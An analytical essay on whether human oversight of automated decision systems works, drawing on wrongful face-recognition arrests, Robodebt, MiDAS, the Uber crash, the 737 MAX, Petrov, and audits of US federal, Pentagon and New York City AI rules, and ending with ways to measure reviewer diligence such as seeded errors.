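In January 2025, the Washington Post counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a face-recognition match. More cases have emerged since. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman. After a face-recognition search, she had picked him from a line-up, although he was about eight inches taller than the man she had described. He spent more than two days in custody. In July, officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. She remained in jail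 until Christmas Eve, when bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud helped to free her. The Guardian reported in February 2026 that British police had arrested Alvi Choudhury in January for a burglary about 100 miles from his home, also after a mistaken match.

These counts are minimums. A suspect may never learn that police used face recognition, and the arrest of an innocent person who pleads guilty to get out of jail won't be counted as wrongful. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches led to correct arrests.

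### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

Michigan is a rare case where automated fraud accusations can be compared with ones that involved people. In October 2013, the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, software that searched claimants' records for signs of fraud. When it found a discrepancy, such as a difference between the earnings reported by a claimant and by an employer, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire. Many of these people had stopped checking their accounts because they were no longer claiming benefits. If they didn't reply within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud and demand the money back, plus a penalty of four times the amount.

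The agency later reviewed its findings of fraud from the two years before it stopped fully automated decisions. Robert Charette reported the results in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2018:

| | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |

The error rate was about half as high in cases with human involvement, but the agency didn't assign cases at random, and staff may have handled those with better evidence. The figures also cover only people whom the agency accused, so they don't show how many false accusations staff rejected or how many real frauds they missed. "Some human involvement" could mean anything from a telephone interview to a click.

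Even on the most favourable reading, staff approved roughly 10,000 false findings of fraud. They had the authority to reject an accusation, but they judged cases after the claimant had failed to answer a message she may never have seen. An employee who took that silence as evidence of guilt would have repeated the software's mistake. Phoning the claimant would have been a much better check than reviewing the file again.

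### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, removed a useful human check. Officers had previously investigated discrepancies between benefit recipients' reported income and their tax records before demanding money. Under Robodebt, the system spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and often treated the result as their actual fortnightly income. If a man earned $26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six, the system would assign him $1,000 of income every fortnight, including those when he earned nothing, and so calculate a debt he didn't owe.

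Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaged income to calculate welfare debts, and recipients had to disprove them, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging income might be unlawful. They had the relevant knowledge and enough time but no power to stop the scheme, and officials went ahead.

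The Dutch tax authority used a model to give applications for childcare benefits a risk score. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores and had the authority to investigate and stop payments. But according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials received no explanation of why the model had given an application a high score.

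An official who knows only that a family is "high risk" can't check whether the reason is sound, and may search the file until she finds a mistake. In the Netherlands, the authority could reclaim a family's whole allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, over a small mistake such as a missing signature. The wider affair harmed tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause. The authority also pursued families the model hadn't selected, and legislators and courts had long accepted its harsh repayment rules.

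### The driver of Uber's test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel so that she could brake or steer if necessary, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each change erased the history it needed to predict her path. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited another second because Uber had added a delay to prevent needless emergency braking. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for a driver relying on it to react, though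 the board thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. The company had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Although Vasquez was also at fault, the case is one of the clearest examples of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

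### Four seconds in a Boeing 737 MAX

Attentive pilots were unable to prevent two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. In both, a faulty reading from one sensor activated MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The pilots could switch off the motor MCAS used, but Boeing hadn't mentioned the software in the pilots' manuals, so the crew of Lion Air Flight 610 didn't know it existed. They saw conflicting speed and altitude readings and felt a control column shaking to warn of a stall.

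Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. According to a 2020 report by a US congressional committee, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The second crew, on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, knew about MCAS and cut power to the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they apparently couldn't turn the backup wheel by hand.

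The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew encountered the same fault on the same aircraft. An extra pilot was travelling in the cockpit, and the crew saved the aircraft by switching off the motor, then flew on to Jakarta. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's report left out both the shaking control column and the fact that they had switched off the motor. The airline's engineers therefore didn't know how serious the fault was, and the aircraft took off again the next morning with 189 people on board.

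### Stanislav Petrov and the disasters that don't happen

The best-known successful check took place on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre. The satellite system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to advise his superiors. He couldn't order or forbid a counterattack, but his report would influence those who could. He reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

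Petrov had several advantages that the people in the other cases lacked. He was an engineer who knew that the system was new and unreliable. He could compare its alarm with other sources, and ground radar showed no missiles. He also doubted the alarm because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. Even so, he later said he had been only about half sure that the alarm was false. His superiors might also have held back without his advice, so it isn't certain that he prevented a war.

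The incident became public only in the 1990s. Petrov said his superiors had reprimanded him for not keeping the log up to date during the alarm. Most successful checks leave even less evidence. If an officer looks at a recent photograph and takes a school off a target list, nobody opens an inquiry because nobody has died. Aviation is a partial exception, because American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA since 1976, while loan officers and detectives have no comparable system.

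### What the cases have in common

Reviewers most often failed because they had no independent information. The lawyers in the Minab case apparently relied on the database's label, and the witness in Detroit watched the same video as the examiner. Another reviewer with the same material wouldn't have helped much, but a recent satellite photograph in the first case or a phone call to Robert Williams in the second probably would have.

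Lack of time explains only some of the failures. It was decisive for the Patriot crews and the 737 pilots, but about ten months passed between the face match and Williams's arrest, and the American database was wrong for about a decade. In the slower cases, people had the time and authority to check, but nobody required them to, or their superiors wanted results quickly.

Managers had also often removed another safeguard beforehand, which left more depending on the people who remained. Uber had taken the second person out of the car, and Australia had stopped having officers investigate discrepancies. A former official told the Associated Press that the Pentagon had cut the office that updated its lists of schools, hospitals and other sites it shouldn't strike.

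This pattern is suggestive, but we can't tell from cases like these how often human oversight fails, because investigators study disasters and journalists pick the worst of them. If reviewers were rushed in nine out of ten accidents, but also on nine out of ten days when nothing went wrong, we would learn little from the accidents about the effect of rushing.

Hindsight makes the mistakes look more obvious than they were. Anyone who now looks at pictures of the Minab building knows that it was a school, but the officers had thousands of targets and didn't know which records were wrong. This is a reason to judge people mainly by what they could have known at the time. It doesn't excuse commanders who bypassed warnings about old data, because those warnings existed before the strike.

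These investigations usually have no comparison group. Nobody knows how many aircraft a fully automatic Patriot would have shot down, or how many innocent people Detroit's detectives would have arrested without face recognition. Michigan comes closest to having a comparison group, but even there the two groups of cases may have differed. A single case can still show that a safeguard is insufficient. For instance, a rule requiring a trained person to confirm a face match before an arrest would not by itself have protected Robert Williams, because a trained examiner confirmed the match in his case.

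## Audits, surveys and interviews on whether the rules are carried out

Unlike accident investigations, audits and surveys also cover organisations with no known failures. But most check paperwork, such as whether an employer posted a notice, and few observe a person reviewing a decision.

### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

The White House memo M-25-21 gave federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to adopt minimum safeguards for high-impact AI or stop using it. Agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses, which lets outsiders partly check compliance. The Brookings think-tank study *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in the 2025 inventories, including 445 high-impact ones. The entries for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some required information about safeguards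 such as testing, monitoring or appeals.

A missing entry doesn't prove that nobody tested the system, and some agencies added details around the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has 215 of the 445 uses according to GovExec (2026), filled in the nine safeguard fields for the 90 it has deployed. It also retired four uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, which exempted them from the requirements.

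Other agencies did less. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply, and several didn't reply (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring plan as unfinished and the independent review as not done. The State Department gave no information about appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health, Transportation and Commerce had neither posted updates nor replied. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them through biometric matching.

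Agencies rarely used waivers, which officially exempt a system from the rules. FedScoop found one in use at the Energy Department, for a document-search tool that the department didn't class as high-impact. Changing a system's label was more common. Brookings matched uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 of those labelled risky in 2024 were labelled high-impact in 2025, while 32 were not. The 32 included software that triages threats at FBI field offices. Meanwhile, the Labor Department's only high-impact use is a program that removes personal details from text.

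In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Agencies determined that another 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not, often for the same reason, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that this test can be very hard to apply, because risky systems often inform a human instead of deciding alone.

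The test also weakens the memo's rule that human oversight doesn't remove a system from the high-impact category. Suppose software ranks 5,000 tips and an analyst has time to read only the top 200. The agency can argue that the analyst's judgment is the principal basis for each investigation, even though the software's ranking alone determines which 4,800 tips go unread. The analyst's role would then help exempt the system from the testing and monitoring that might reveal what she misses.

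The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found more basic gaps. FedScoop reports that the Small Business Administration didn't publish its legally required AI inventory until spring 2026, although it had used AI since at least 2021, when it deployed a tool to prevent fraud in pandemic loans.

### Responsible AI at the Pentagon

The public inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so outsiders know less about their use of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review, gives the Defense Department's own count of 378 AI uses. Officials thought the real number was probably higher.

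The GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department in summer 2025, asking each about one AI system. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three didn't know. Four said their offices hadn't identified the system's operational risks, and four said none of the system's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI. But nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

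The GAO warned that its sample of ten systems can't represent all 378. A respondent who didn't know about monitoring may also have been the wrong person to ask. The findings about the central office are firmer because they don't depend on a sample. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. A council meant to resolve problems across the department didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Of 64 lines of work planned in 2022, 29 were unfinished in April 2026.

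The department accepted the GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. But the survey came before Secretary Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" in January 2026, so future auditors may hold the department to a different standard.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for racial and gender bias. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law doesn't require anyone to review the tools' decisions. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but employers have to provide one only if another law requires it.

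About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for these documents, searching as a prospective applicant would. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice.

The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge this for themselves, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge them. Two firms could use identical software, and the one that said its recruiters gave more weight to the interview would owe candidates nothing under the law. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but can't count the ones that break the law, which is the problem *Null Compliance* is named after.

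Nearly all the published audits reported selection rates that met the "four-fifths" rule of thumb, under which each group's rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. This is weak evidence that hiring tools are fair, because the law doesn't require a tool to pass and an employer with a bad result has a reason to hide it. The fine for hiding it is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a discrimination case could cost far more.

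The audits also had serious gaps. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 they could find up to November 2024, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many lacked data on applicants' sex or race. If a tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, the women's rate is 84% of the men's. But if another 200 applicants didn't state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the true figure is 70%. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a failure of this kind.

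For tools that score candidates, auditors have to report how many people in each group scored above the median. An employer that interviews 30 of 2,000 applicants learns little from this, because women could make up half of the top 1,000 and hardly any of the top 30.

Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, called it "ineffective" in December 2025. The city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. Even a working hotline would have had limited effect, because candidates can't easily complain about an audit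 if they don't know that the employer used a tool. The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

### What overseers say about the work

Researchers less often ask overseers what the work is like. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to check the grading.

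Many participants tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak and look for mistakes there, or to concentrate on borderline grades. Some also favoured answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. An overseer who chooses cases because they are easy or enjoyable could check many of them and still miss the ones most likely to be wrong.

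The participants wanted to know exactly what their responsibilities were and how the AI reached its grades. They also wanted to contribute something meaningful and to exchange views with other overseers and the AI. Similarly, the recruiters and bankers whom the Joint Research Centre interviewed wanted clearer guidance on overrides and feedback on their decisions. The workshops had twelve people doing a simulated task, so they can't show how much time or authority real overseers have. They do suggest that a conscientious person with an impossible workload may check everything badly unless someone tells her what to prioritise.

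Interviews with people in security roles point to problems higher up in organisations. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and Britain, six of them in IT infrastructure or cyber security. Five of those six described a rush to adopt AI without proper attention to risk, and all six said it was hard to explain what AI models do. Two of the six said that auditors face financial pressure to approve a company's compliance, which is a reason to be careful with clean audit results. Ten of the 15 wanted clearer lines of responsibility. McCormack and colleagues recruited people through their own professional networks, so these counts don't show how common the problems are elsewhere.

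At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staffing cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let AI agents work without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency monitored its networks continuously. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection told the same conference that he favoured humans in the loop. Rojas is at least candid about resources. An agency that keeps the approval step but cuts the staff who do it may end up with much the same oversight as one that drops the step, while appearing to have more.

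### A human reviewer makes AI more acceptable

According to research reviewed in In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, people are more comfortable with AI in medicine, courts and other high-stakes settings when a person is involved. They may expect that person to catch mistakes, consider their circumstances, explain the decision or be open to persuasion. The review doesn't give the size of this effect, and attitudes may change as people get used to AI. Even a person with a purely symbolic role can make an automated process feel more familiar, according to the review.

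A human check that doesn't work can increase harm by making more people willing to use a program. Suppose a diagnostic program is wrong in 2% of cases and 10,000 patients are willing to use it. The hospital adds a doctor who signs every diagnosis without catching any errors, and 5,000 more patients agree to use the program. The number of wrong diagnoses rises from 200 to 300. Green's objection that oversight policies make people accept software they would otherwise reject is partly about this effect.

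Whether those 5,000 patients are worse off depends on what they would have done otherwise. If they would have seen doctors who are wrong in 1% of cases, the signature leads to 50 extra wrong diagnoses, but if those doctors are wrong in 4% of cases, it prevents 100. A useless check can therefore do some good by persuading people to use a better service, but it misleads them, and it would persuade them just as well to use a worse one.

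In-Mind points out that the EU's AI Act is meant to encourage people to adopt trustworthy AI as well as to reduce its risks. A reviewer who encourages adoption without reducing risks could still look successful in figures on public confidence.

One reply is that trust in an answerable person has value even if she catches no errors. In-Mind criticises the AI Act for focusing on risk and overlooking other benefits of human involvement, such as explanations and the chance to contest a decision. This criticism seems right, but a doctor who can neither explain a diagnosis nor change it provides neither benefit. A hospital could check whether its doctors provide these benefits by counting how many patients who asked for an explanation got one specific to their case, and how often an objection led the doctor to reconsider.

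### How to tell whether anyone looked

Documents can prove that an organisation has a review step, but not that anyone examined the case. An agency can truthfully record that it trained its reviewers and offers appeals while those reviewers approve everything. Documents can also make an organisation look worse than it is. Friedler noticed that Veterans Affairs published less detail about its safeguards in 2025 than in 2024, but accepted that it might still be taking the same care. New York's bias audits test only the tool, so they don't show whether the recruiter using it examines each case.

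Agencies could learn more from working records, starting with overrides. A single override rate is hard to interpret, but an agency can compare officials who receive files at random. If one official overrides 1% of a large number of files and another overrides 12%, at least one of them must be deciding more than 5% of files wrongly, however often the system is wrong.

Review times are easy to collect and can show that a review was inadequate, but they are weaker evidence that a review was careful. Nobody can read a 40-page file in 20 seconds, but an official who keeps it open for half an hour may not have been reading it. Recording which documents the official opened also helps. The AI Act's logging rules don't clearly require either record for most high-risk systems.

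An agency can measure what an official catches most directly by planting mistakes, called seeded errors, in her workload. It needs to plant enough of them to get a precise estimate. If she catches 30 of 50, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%. The seeded errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones and arrive unannounced, because officials who know that a test is under way may read more carefully until it ends.

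An agency can only plant the kinds of mistake it already knows about. To find others, it could give a random sample of files to a second official without showing her the software's recommendation. Suppose she reaches the same answer as the software in 90% of cases, while the first official, who saw the recommendation, agreed with it in 99%. The recommendation probably influenced the first official, but it may have made his decisions more accurate. To find out, the agency would have to investigate the cases where the two officials disagree, ideally by gathering information that neither of them had.
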